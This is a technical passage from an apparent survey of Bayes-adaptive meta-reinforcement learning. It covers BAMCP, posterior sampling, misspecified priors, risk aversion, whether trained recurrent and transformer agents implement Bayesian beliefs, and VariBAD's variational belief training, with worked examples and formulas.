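The algorithm is fast because it never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Its beliefs are still correct because each node stands for a history, and simulations of tasks that make this history likely reach the node more often. In the example, only simulations that drew task 1 can reach the node where Check has revealed task 1. The algorithm learns that Left gives a reward of 10 at that node and uses this to update its estimate of Check's value. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which extends the method to recorded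 data, proves that the mixture of tasks at each node matches the true belief. The proof requires that the choice of action at a node does not depend on which task the simulation drew.

Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows. In their experiments, it had at most 1.5 seconds to plan each step. It scored 965 in a maze, where the next-best method scored 818, and 32.7 in a 10-by-10 grid, where the next-best scored 21.8. On a simpler problem with two loops of states, it led by only 387.6 to 386.

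### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one task from its belief, follows the best policy for that task, updates its belief with what it observes and draws again. This avoids planning over beliefs. Thompson introduced the idea in 1933 for clinical trials, and many authors call it Thompson sampling. Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning method, also explores this way.

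BAMCP and posterior sampling both draw tasks from the belief. BAMCP combines many draws into one plan, which cannot depend on which task is real until the simulated observations reveal it. Posterior sampling plans for a single draw as if it were known to be the real task.

In the example, such an agent draws task 1 or task 2 with equal probability and goes Left or Right accordingly. This first move is equally likely to earn 10 or −20 and reveals the task either way, so the agent collects 85 on average, compared with 89 for checking first. It never plays Check or Safe, because neither is the best action when the task is known. With only one step available, it averages −5, although Safe would earn 1.

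The loss can be much larger than 4. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a problem with $k$ ordinary actions, one of which always pays 1 while the others pay 0. Another action never pays more than ½, but the amount it pays identifies the winner. The best plan takes this revealing action once. Posterior sampling never takes it and tries the ordinary actions one by one. With 100 ordinary actions, it fails an average of 49.5 times before its first success.

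Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, tested posterior sampling on a bandit problem with 20 arms, 16 possible tasks and ten steps. Four of the arms give little reward but help to identify the task. Posterior sampling never pulled them, even with the correct prior. An agent that looked one step ahead and chose the action whose result would be most useful pulled one of them first and did much better.

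The agent must also decide how long to keep each draw. In the tutorial's corridor example, the agent starts in the middle and does not know which end has the reward. If it draws a new task at every step, it keeps changing direction, and with ten cells on each side it needs on the order of 1,000 episodes to reach an end for the first time. If it keeps its draw for a whole episode, it reaches an end in the first episode. In the Left and Right example, however, long commitment is a mistake, because an agent that kept its first draw for all ten steps would earn 100 or −200, for an average of −50.

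Posterior sampling saves computation because the agent has to solve only one ordinary MDP per episode, as Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) point out in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. They say that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy, but they prove a limit on its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the task. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the expected regret grows no faster than about $|S|\sqrt{|A|H^3K}$, whatever the prior. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate.

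*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) improved this to about $\sqrt{|S||A|H^3K}$, also for any prior. If the rules can change between steps of an episode, no algorithm can have a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If the rules are the same at every step, as they usually are in meta-reinforcement learning tasks, the best possible rate is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

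These guarantees are of little use for short meta-episodes. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than $HK$ in total, and even ignoring constants, the bound of Goo and Hong falls below that only when $K$ exceeds $|S||A|H$. In the gridworld, that is 25 × 5 × 15 = 1,875 episodes, but a meta-episode has only four. Actual losses are far smaller than the bound, because the bound must also hold for agents that know almost nothing at the start.

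Some methods need little computation, like posterior sampling, but also consider how much information an action provides. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proposes a rule that divides the square of each action's expected regret by the information the action provides about which action is best, then picks the action with the smallest ratio. In the example, at even odds, Left and Right each have an expected regret of 15, Check has 11 and Safe has 9. Safe has an infinite ratio because it provides no information. Check has a lower ratio than Left or Right, so the rule picks Check first. The rule ignores how much time remains, and would pick Check even if there were only one step.

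### When the prior is wrong

The accuracy of the agent's belief depends on the prior it starts from. In meta-reinforcement learning, this prior comes from the training tasks, so it is wrong if the agent later encounters tasks at different frequencies than in training.

Suppose the agent in the example gives task 1 a probability of 0.8, but task 1 comes up only 20% of the time. Its belief is above 19/30, so it goes Left. It expects to earn 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, but it earns 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76 on average, because it usually starts with a loss of 20. Checking first would earn 89 however often each task comes up. With the correct prior, the agent would go Right and earn 94.

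| Agent | Average return when task 1 has frequency 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy, correct prior | 94 |
| Posterior sampling, correct prior | 90.4 |
| Check first | 89 |
| Posterior sampling, prior of 0.8 | 79.6 |
| Bayes-optimal policy for a prior of 0.8 | 76 |

The Bayes-optimal policy does best when its prior is correct and worst when its prior is wrong, because it relies fully on that prior, whereas posterior sampling still draws the less likely task 20% of the time. An agent that starts with even odds also has the wrong prior, but it checks which task it faces and earns 89, so a vague prior does less damage here than a confidently wrong one.

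Simchowitz and colleagues proved a general limit on what a wrong prior can cost posterior sampling in a bandit problem. If $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the correct one, and the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most $B$, then using the wrong prior changes the expected return over $H^+$ steps by at most

$$2\,(H^+)^2\, \epsilon\, B.$$

The horizon appears squared for two reasons. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most $2\epsilon$ on average, so the chance that it ever changes a choice is at most $2H^+\epsilon$. After that, the agent can lose up to $B$ at every step.

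In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.6 and $B$ is 30, so the limit is 3,600, although no agent can lose more than 300 in ten steps. Posterior sampling actually loses 90.4 − 79.6 = 10.8. With a horizon of ten, the formula gives a limit below 300 only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.05. Simchowitz and colleagues nevertheless show that the limit is tight up to a constant factor in the worst case. In problems with many more actions than steps, they found priors that are very close together for which the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

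Their result covers agents whose choices change only slightly when their belief changes slightly. The Bayes-optimal policy is not of this kind, since it switches abruptly from Check to Left at 19/30. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, give a limit for this case. If costs lie between 0 and $C_{max}$ at each step, a policy that is Bayes-optimal for an estimated prior $\hat f$ loses at most

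$$2\, C_{max}\, H^+\, \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_1$$

compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the true prior $f$, where the last factor is the sum of the differences between the two priors. The limit grows only in proportion to the horizon. The proof compares each policy's average under the two priors. A fixed policy's average changes by at most $C_{max}H^+$ times the difference between the priors, and this change can count twice, once for each policy. In the example, the limit is 720 and the loss is 18, so this formula is also informative only when the two priors are close.

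A wrong prior often does less harm over a longer meta-episode. In the example, the mistaken agent discovers the true task after one step, so its total loss stays at 18 however long the meta-episode lasts. But a wrong prior can prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a case where the prior assigns almost no probability to any risky arm being best. Posterior sampling then rarely tries one, and its average loss per step stays above a fixed positive amount no matter how long it runs.

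Rimon and colleagues learn a prior by estimating the task distribution, placing a small bell curve over each training task. The number of training tasks this requires depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a task. If the distribution is reasonably smooth and one number is enough, as when a goal lies somewhere on a half-circle, halving their upper bound on the error takes about eight times as many training tasks. If describing a task takes ten numbers, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many.

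Correlations between the rewards of different actions also matter. Simchowitz and colleagues trained agents on a six-armed bandit with two groups of arms, where good arms tend to be in the same group. An agent that learned only each arm's average reward stopped improving well below the level of one that also learned these correlations. After 5,000 training tasks, the second agent did about as well as one given the correct prior. As a precaution, *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) widens the prior it estimates from earlier tasks, so that the agent begins each new task less certain than the estimate alone would make it.

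### Agents that avoid bad outcomes

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the average return, so it may carry a small risk of disaster if the average is high enough. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of a taxi service whose route through the city centre is fastest on average but occasionally very slow. The service may prefer a route that is slower on average but more reliable.

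They replace the average with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 20%. In the ten-step example, suppose an agent correctly believes task 1 has a probability of 0.8. Going Left earns 100 in 80% of cases and 70 in the other 20%, so it averages 94 overall but 70 over the worst 20%. Checking first always earns 89, so a risk-averse agent checks. It prefers Left only when its belief in task 1 exceeds about 0.93, compared with 0.63 for an agent that maximises the average.

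Rigter and colleagues prove that this measure equals the average return against an adversary that can change both the prior and the transition probabilities, within limits. If the agent cares about the worst 20%, the adversary can make any course of events up to five times as likely. In the example, this is enough to raise the probability of task 2 from 0.2 to 1. Risk aversion can therefore also protect an agent from a wrong prior. The agent that mistakenly gives task 1 a probability of 0.8 would check and earn 89 instead of 76. If its prior were correct, the same caution would lower its average return by 5.

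A risk-averse plan is even harder to compute than a Bayes-optimal one, because the planner must consider the adversary's choices as well as the agent's. Rigter and colleagues use a tree search related to BAMCP. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the same risk measure with posterior sampling. Its agent underestimates the value of its options while it is unsure of the transition probabilities, and this error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

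## What a memory trained only on reward can represent

An agent can act on its uncertainty without an explicit belief. RL²'s network, for example, has no component dedicated to estimating how probable each task is. Theory predicts that such an agent will still learn the Bayes-optimal policy if training goes well. Experiments confirm this on small problems, but on harder ones training often falls short of that policy.

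### Why maximising return is enough

The argument comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

1. For a given prior, the history determines the belief. Any policy that acts on the belief is therefore also a policy that acts on the history.
2. RL² searches among policies that act on the history. It raises their return over the meta-episode, averaged over tasks drawn from $p(M)$.
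3. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest such average. If the network can represent this policy and training reaches the maximum, the trained agent earns the same expected return.

The network never has to apply Bayes' rule, because training runs that share a history already come from each task in the proportions the rule gives. In the signal example, the signal appears with probability 0.6 in task 1 and 0.4 in task 2. Suppose training runs 500 meta-episodes in each task. The signal appears at the first step in about 300 of the task 1 runs and 200 of the task 2 runs, so 60% of the runs that begin with the signal belong to task 1, which is the belief Bayes' rule gives. The signal appears again at the second step in about 180 + 80 = 260 of these 500 runs, or 52%. A network that accurately predicts the second step in these runs must output 52%, which is the average of the two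 tasks' predictions weighted by the belief.

The same thing happens with rewards. In the example with the actions Left, Right, Safe and Check, the agent's history is empty at the first step in both tasks, so it cannot go Left in one and Right in the other. Over many runs, each action's average reward at that step is its average over the two tasks. After a check that reveals task 1, Left always earns 10 because every run with that history is a task 1 run. Checking first has the highest total reward, so training that finds the maximum produces an agent that checks.

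The memory only needs a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for later decisions, and this need not be a list of probabilities. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, since the probability of heads after $n_H$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(n_H + 1)/(t + 2)$. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible histories but only 11 pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on this problem. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the grid of counts. Other problems have no such compact summary, and the number of histories the network has to tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the meta-episode.

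The training signal determines which policy the network learns. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to predict the best action for the hidden task learns posterior sampling. In the four-action example, the best action for a known task is always Left or Right, so the network never learns to check and gets less reward than an agent trained on return could.

All of this assumes that the network is large enough, that training reaches the optimum and that new tasks come from the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption "very strong". Even when all three hold, the agent is best only on average. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral to risk and ambiguity, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. It modifies training to make agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity. Ortega and colleagues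 suggest changing how often each task appears in training according to how well the agent does on it, which resembles the adversary that Rigter and colleagues use in planning.

### Trained networks and exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 problems with known exact solutions in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). In ten of them, the network had to predict the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each problem, they trained ten recurrent networks from different random starting weights and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes.

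For the prediction problems, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and summed it over the 20 steps. For a coin whose bias could be anything with equal probability, the sum fell from 3.18 before training to 0.006 afterwards. The median after training was at most 0.066 on all ten problems. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks' reward shortfall was about 2% to 5% of the untrained networks'.

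Mikulik and colleagues also fitted a second network to translate the trained agent's memory into the statistics that the exact agent keeps, such as its counts, and let the exact agent act on the translation. It behaved almost the same as the trained agent, which means that the memory contains those statistics. The reverse translation worked less well. In one of the bandits, the reward changed by 0.011 with the first translation and by 0.430 with the reverse, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. The exact agent has a single state for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the network may store them differently, and training on reward does not require it to merge them.

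For the bandits, the translation is weaker evidence than the rewards are. Even an untrained network's memory of 512 numbers allowed a fairly accurate translation, probably because a random recurrent network tends to give each history a different memory state. An untrained network can therefore hold the information that a belief requires, and training adds the ability to use it.

Mikulik and colleagues also replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the most recent steps, and it performed much worse when this window was short. On some problems, a network with a window as long as the episode performed almost as well as the recurrent network. On others, performance levelled off below the recurrent network's as the window grew.

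These problems are easy by benchmark standards because the episodes are short and the environment has no state that the agent's actions could change. On the larger bandit of Duan and colleagues, RL² fell short of the Gittins index because of its training rather than the size of its memory.

### A memory that averages its past

Melo's agent in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network. It reprocesses its whole queue of recent steps each time it acts.

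1. An embedding network turns each step in the queue into a working memory $\phi_n$.
2. Three learned matrices turn each working memory into three further vectors, a query $q_n$, a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$.
3. The network compares the query of the current step $t$ with the key of every step in the queue and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{t,n} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

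where $d$ is the length of a key. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

4. The output is the weighted average of the values, $\mu_t = \sum_n \alpha_{t,n} v_n$.
5. Several of these averages run side by side. A small feed-forward network combines them, and the next layer repeats the process on the results.
6. A final network turns the last layer's vector for the current step into an action.

The matrices stay fixed after training, but the weights $\alpha_{t,n}$ depend on the queue, so the same network can behave differently in different tasks. As in RL², reward is the only training signal.

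To describe what this averaging achieves, Melo's Theorem 4.1 treats the attention weights as probabilities over a layer's inputs and scores a candidate vector by its average cosine similarity to those inputs. According to the theorem, the attention output scores at least as high as any single input, and Melo calls such an output a consensus representation. For example, if two inputs are at right angles and have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the first input scores 0.75 and the weighted average scores 0.79. The published proof uses plain dot products, which give the weighted average a score of 0.625, below the first input's 0.75. The result does hold once the average is rescaled to length one, as cosine similarity requires.

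The theorem's probabilities are over the steps in the queue and its output is a single vector, so it does not provide a distribution over tasks. It also holds for any attention weights, including those of an untrained network, so it cannot show that the agent has learned to represent its uncertainty.

Melo tested the idea on an agent trained on the cheetah speed tasks. From layer to layer, the vectors came closer to the last layer's vector and better predicted the agent's own actions. This shows that the layers converge on a decision, but an agent that ignored its uncertainty could produce the same pattern.

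The best queue length depended on how ambiguous the tasks were. In Meta-World's reaching task, the reward depends on the distance from the gripper to a hidden target, so one reward fits every target on a sphere around the gripper. Training was fastest with a queue of 50 steps, the longest Melo tried. In the cheetah speed tasks, one reward fits at most two target speeds. Training was faster with five steps than with one, 25 or 50, although every version reached the same final performance.

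### When an average hides the uncertainty

Suppose the cheetah's target speed is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the penalty at each step is the distance between its speed and the target. An agent that remembers only the average target would start with 1.5 and might run at that speed. Its penalty would then be 0.5 per step in both tasks, so it would learn nothing about the target and its average would stay at 1.5. Over ten steps, the penalties would add up to 5.

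An agent that runs at 1 first receives a penalty of either 0 or 1. The average is also 0.5, but this penalty identifies the target, so the agent can match it from then on. Its average total penalty over ten steps is 0.5, a tenth of the other agent's.

With only two targets, a policy could learn to treat an average of 1.5 as a sign of uncertainty, since neither target is 1.5. This fails with three equally likely targets of 1, 1.5 and 2, where the average also starts at 1.5. If the agent runs at 1.5, its penalty is 0 when the target is 1.5 and 0.5 otherwise. The average stays at 1.5 either way, so the memory is the same whether the agent has just confirmed its guess or ruled it out. Running at 1.5 for all ten steps gives an average total penalty of 3.3. An agent with the full belief could first run at 1.4, where the three targets give penalties of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. That step identifies the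 target at an average penalty of 0.37.

A transformer can avoid this mistake because attention averages vectors, and a vector can hold much more than an average speed. In the signal example, the network could represent a step with the signal as +1 and a step without it as −1. If 12 of 20 steps had the signal, the average is 0.2. Multiplying by 20 gives a lead of 4, which corresponds to a belief of about 84%. The network also needs the number of steps, because the same average after five steps gives a lead of only 1 and a belief of 60%. It can compute this number from the position codes in its input. With more tasks, each observation's vector can have one entry per task, holding the logarithm of the observation's probability under that task. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires.

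A network that keeps only the mean has therefore failed to learn something that it could represent. Training can get stuck at this point because trying a different speed is useful only if the agent uses what it learns in later steps, and the agent can learn to do so only if it sometimes tries different speeds. Randomness in its actions during training helps. With two targets, a cheetah that happens to run at 1.4 receives a penalty of 0.4 or 0.6, which is enough to identify the task.

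### Predicting with thousands of possible tasks

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, tested transformers on a problem with many more possible tasks. In their benchmark, MetaHMM, each task is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between 20 hidden states and emits one of 50 symbols at each step. Combining a set of shared building blocks gives 12,288 tasks. The transformer predicts the next symbol, and an exact algorithm computes the Bayesian prediction for comparison. The transformer takes no actions, so the benchmark tests inference but not exploration.

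The first predictions were almost exact. The error then rose over the next few symbols, while many tasks were still possible, and fell steadily as the sequence grew longer. All four models, which had 1.1 million to 25 million parameters, showed this early rise, although it was smaller in the larger models. Gagnon and colleagues also trained on sequences of random length, so that short sequences made up more of the data, but the predictions did not improve significantly. They suspect the error rises because the models do a fixed amount of computation per symbol, and averaging over thousands of possible tasks is harder than predicting from a known one.

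Their remedy is a Monte Carlo procedure, which replaces an exact average with an average over random draws.

1. Run the trained transformer on 100 symbols from a task, enough to identify it, and average its internal states into a vector $z$ that stands for the task.
2. Fine-tune the transformer to predict symbols when it also receives $z$.
3. Train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples, to generate plausible values of $z$ from a short sequence.
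4. To predict the next symbol, draw several values of $z$, make a prediction with each and average the results.

With five draws, the smallest model was about as accurate as a plain transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and more draws improved it further. This comparison excludes the diffusion model, which Gagnon and colleagues deliberately made larger than necessary. For the largest transformer, the procedure was worse than plain prediction at every number of draws. They suggest that this transformer may already be close to the exact answer, or that the diffusion model may have trouble generating the longer vectors. Separating task inference from prediction helped only when the original network was too small for the problem.

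### Do trained transformers sample from a posterior?

A decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict the best action in a task from a sequence of actions and rewards, instead of learning to maximize reward. Researchers record a sequence for each training task, which can come from a random policy, and label it with that task's best action. In a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it samples each action from its predicted probabilities. This is much like the imitation training that Ortega and colleagues described, so with unlimited data and a large enough network it should produce a posterior sampler.

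In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether in-context reinforcement learning does posterior sampling in practice. This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied separated latent MDPs. They tested small transformers on three kinds of bandits with five or ten arms, checking two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet, whatever its prior.

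The first condition is that the action probabilities should depend on the history only through its sufficient statistic. In a bandit with normally distributed rewards and known noise, this statistic is the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. Chen and colleagues sorted the steps of a history by reward, or replaced the individual rewards with others that had the same total for each arm. Neither change should affect the action probabilities.

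The second condition, the martingale property, is that the agent should not expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. In the signal example, the belief in task 1 is 60% after one signal. The agent gives a 52% probability to a second signal, which would raise the belief to 69.2%. Otherwise the belief falls back to 50%. The expected belief is therefore still 60% (0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%). To test this property, the transformer must simulate its own future, including the rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. One learned from labels showing the best action and its reward, and the other learned to continue recordings of Thompson sampling.

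The original transformer and both variants failed the first condition in every test, and the largest p-value for the original was 0.00023. The first variant also failed every martingale test, and the second failed all but two. Sensitivity to the order of the steps was not the main cause. Chen and colleagues changed the architecture of the original transformer and the first variant so that order could not matter, but both networks still failed when the rewards were replaced, and the first variant still failed the martingale tests.

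The tiny p-values show that the deviations are real, but not that they are large. With 5,000 samples per test, a shift in one probability of only a tenth of its sample-to-sample standard deviation gives a p-value of around $10^{-12}$. Each martingale test also started from a single fixed history, so it gives little evidence about how the network behaves on others.

### What the violations cost

In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, the variant trained on Thompson sampling had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling, even though it failed nearly all of the tests, because return depends on the actions and not on the exact probabilities behind them. In the four-action example, suppose that the correct belief in task 1 is 0.60 but the agent's memory corresponds to 0.65. The agent goes Left when it should check, and loses 1 point out of about 89. The loss is small because the two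 actions are almost equally good near the point where the best choice changes. The cheetah that keeps only the average loses much more, since its memory does not distinguish situations that call for different actions.

Small errors in the probabilities matter more when the agent uses them for something besides choosing its next action. An agent that stops exploring once it is 95% sure can stop too early if its confidence tends to drift upwards. An agent that plans by simulating its own future would build the same drift into its plans. Errors could also grow when the histories differ from those in training. The performance comparisons did not test this, because they used new bandits from the training distribution.

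An agent that fails these tests isn't necessarily worse, because posterior sampling is not the best policy. In the four-action example, a network that checked first would earn more than posterior sampling does. The bandits in these tests have no action like Check. For problems that have one, it is more useful to compare the agent with the exact optimum, as Mikulik and colleagues did, but computing that optimum is feasible only for small problems.

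## How VariBAD learns a belief and feeds it to the policy

An agent trained only on reward often falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy on harder problems. VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning) also trains the agent's memory to support predictions of rewards and next states. The policy receives a summary of this memory that includes a measure of uncertainty. Zintgraf and colleagues designed the method to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy of the BAMDP without planning.

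### Three networks and a short vector

An exact belief would assign a probability to every possible reward function and transition function. In deep reinforcement learning these functions are themselves networks, possibly with millions of weights. VariBAD therefore assumes that all tasks share one reward function and one transition function, and that only a short vector $m$, the latent task variable, differs from task to task:

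$$R_i(r \mid s, a, s') \approx R(r \mid s, a, s'; m_i), \qquad P_i(s' \mid s, a) \approx P(s' \mid s, a; m_i).$$

Nobody decides in advance what the entries of $m$ mean. The vector usually has five of them, and three networks work with it.

- **The encoder**, $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, is a recurrent network much like the one in RL². It processes the history $\tau_{:t}$ step by step. After each step it outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of $m$, which together define a Gaussian distribution. With five entries, that makes ten numbers.
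- **The decoder** takes a value of $m$ and predicts the reward and the next state for a given state and action.
- **The policy**, $\pi_\psi(a_t \mid s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$, receives the environment state together with the means $\mu_t$ and variances $\sigma_t^2$.

VariBAD uses the Gaussian in place of the belief in the BAMDP. Because the policy receives the variances, it can learn to act differently when the encoder's uncertainty about the task is high. The policy has to learn from reward how the Gaussian's ten parameters should affect its actions.

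In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the decoder to predict only rewards, not states, in all the running tasks, even for the walking robot whose physics changes, because this gave better results. Their listed settings for the gridworld, the semicircle task and Meta-World pushing also turn off state prediction.

### The loss for each time step

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses data into a small random vector and the other reconstructs the data from it. Training aims to make the recorded meta-episodes as probable as possible under the decoder. That probability is an average over all values of $m$, which takes too much computation to evaluate, so VariBAD maximises the ELBO, a lower bound on its logarithm. Let $\tau_{:H^+}$ be the states and rewards of the whole meta-episode, with the actions taken as given. The derivation of the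 bound has three steps.

1. Write the probability as an average over $m$, then multiply and divide by the encoder's distribution:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\, p(m)}{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\right].$$

2. Move the logarithm inside the average. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so this step can only lower the value.
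3. Separate the terms:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p(m)\right).$$

The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a prior $p(m)$, penalises the encoder for moving away from that prior.

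A standard autoencoder keeps the same prior throughout. VariBAD uses the encoder's own output from the previous step:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\right).$$

At $t = 0$ the encoder starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry.

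Because the prior at each step is the previous belief, the encoder is penalized for changing its belief, not for holding a definite one. Suppose that finding the goal moves one entry's mean from 0 to 1 and cuts its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The penalty for that change is 2.3. If the belief then stays the same at the next step, the penalty there is zero. With a fixed prior, the penalty would be 2.3 again at every remaining step, and the encoder could reduce it by becoming less certain.

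Zintgraf and colleagues observed this effect. With a fixed prior, the variance in the gridworld rose sharply after the agent had found the goal, and returns were much lower in the semicircle task. When they removed the penalty, the variance collapsed to zero because the encoder gave each history its own point in the latent space, but returns fell only slightly. When they kept the previous Gaussian as the prior but did not let training adjust it, returns fell considerably in all three environments they tried.

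Using the previous belief as a prior only loosely resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the newest observation. VariBAD's reconstruction term instead covers the whole meta-episode at every step.

The reconstruction term is a sum over steps:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m) = \log p(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{H^+-1}\left[\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, m) + \log p(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\right].$$

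The combined objective adds the policy's expected return $\mathcal{J}$:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\mathcal{J}(\psi, \phi)\right]}_{\text{trains the policy}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}_0 + \mathrm{ELBO}_1 + \dots + \mathrm{ELBO}_{H^+}\right]}_{\text{trains the encoder and decoder}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the model's loss against the return. Because the sum includes every $t$, the encoder learns to produce a belief after no evidence, after a little and after a lot.

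A gridworld meta-episode has 60 steps, so the full sum has 61 ELBO terms, each with 60 rewards to predict, or 3,660 predictions in total. The cheetah direction task has 400 steps, which would require about 160,000 predictions. For that task, Zintgraf and colleagues sampled 50 terms and 50 steps per term, which reduces the total to 2,500.

### Why the decoder has to predict the future

An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs only its encoder's input. During VariBAD's training, the rest of the meta-episode has already been recorded, so the loss can also cover steps after the history the encoder received.

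In the gridworld, the goal is never at the start or in the three cells around it, which leaves 21 possible cells. If the agent has searched ten of them without finding the goal, the other 11 are equally likely to contain it, so each holds the goal in one out of 11 training runs that share this history.

The decoder has one output for each cell, the probability of the goal reward there. If the reward occurs in a fraction $p$ of cases and the decoder outputs $y$, its average loss is

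$$-p \ln y - (1 - p)\ln(1 - y),$$

which is lowest at $y = p$. The decoder therefore does best if it predicts zero for the ten visited cells and a positive probability for each of the others. It can do this only if $m$ contains information about which cells the agent has visited, so the encoder has to put it there.

The fraction $p$ is taken over recorded steps, not tasks. An agent that finds the goal stays on it, so one goal produces many rewarded steps, while an empty cell may produce a single step without reward. This pushes the prediction above the true belief, which may explain why the learned probabilities in the gridworld were slightly too high.

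Zintgraf and colleagues compared four choices of what the decoder predicts. They tested each in the gridworld, in the semicircle task and in a task where a four-legged robot must run to a hidden goal.

| Steps the decoder predicts | Gridworld predictions before the goal is found | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | Zero for visited cells, positive for unseen ones | Good |
| Past only | Low everywhere | Lower |
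| Future only | High for unseen cells and for some visited ones | Good |
| Next step only | Low but positive | Lower |

If the model is trained to predict only past rewards, it can predict no reward anywhere and be correct until the agent finds the goal, so training gives the encoder no signal to distinguish visited cells from unseen ones. When it predicts only future rewards, errors about visited cells barely increase the loss, because the agent rarely returns to them. All four versions predicted the goal correctly once the agent had found it, so the choice of what to predict matters only while the agent is still uncertain where the goal is.

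VariBAD can represent uncertainty about the task in two ways. The Gaussian can be wide, so that different draws of $m$ decode to different goals, or it can be narrow around a value of $m$ that decodes to a hedged prediction. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in either of two unseen cells. If half the draws decode to a 99% chance for the first cell and the other half to 1%, the average loss at the first cell is 2.3. If every draw decodes to 50%, the loss is 0.69. The ELBO averages the loss over the draws, so the reconstruction term rewards hedged predictions. The penalty term counteracts this because it increases as the Gaussian narrows.

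Both the means and the variances can therefore encode uncertainty, so a small variance does not prove that the agent has identified its task. Examining the decoder's predictions is safer. The uncertainty encoded in the means may also be why returns fell only slightly in the version whose variance collapsed to zero.

The size of $m$ matters little as long as it isn't too small. With one or two entries, the vector could not hold all the relevant information and the policy failed to adapt. Larger sizes all worked well, and even 1,000 entries in the gridworld lowered performance only slightly.

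### Training and test time

Training alternates between collecting data and updating the networks.

1. Draw a batch of tasks and run the current policy in each for a meta-episode. The encoder outputs new means and variances after every step.
2. Add the meta-episodes to a large buffer that also holds data from earlier policies.
3. Update the policy on the newest data only. Zintgraf and colleagues mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that needs data from the current policy. It treats the means and variances as part of the observation.
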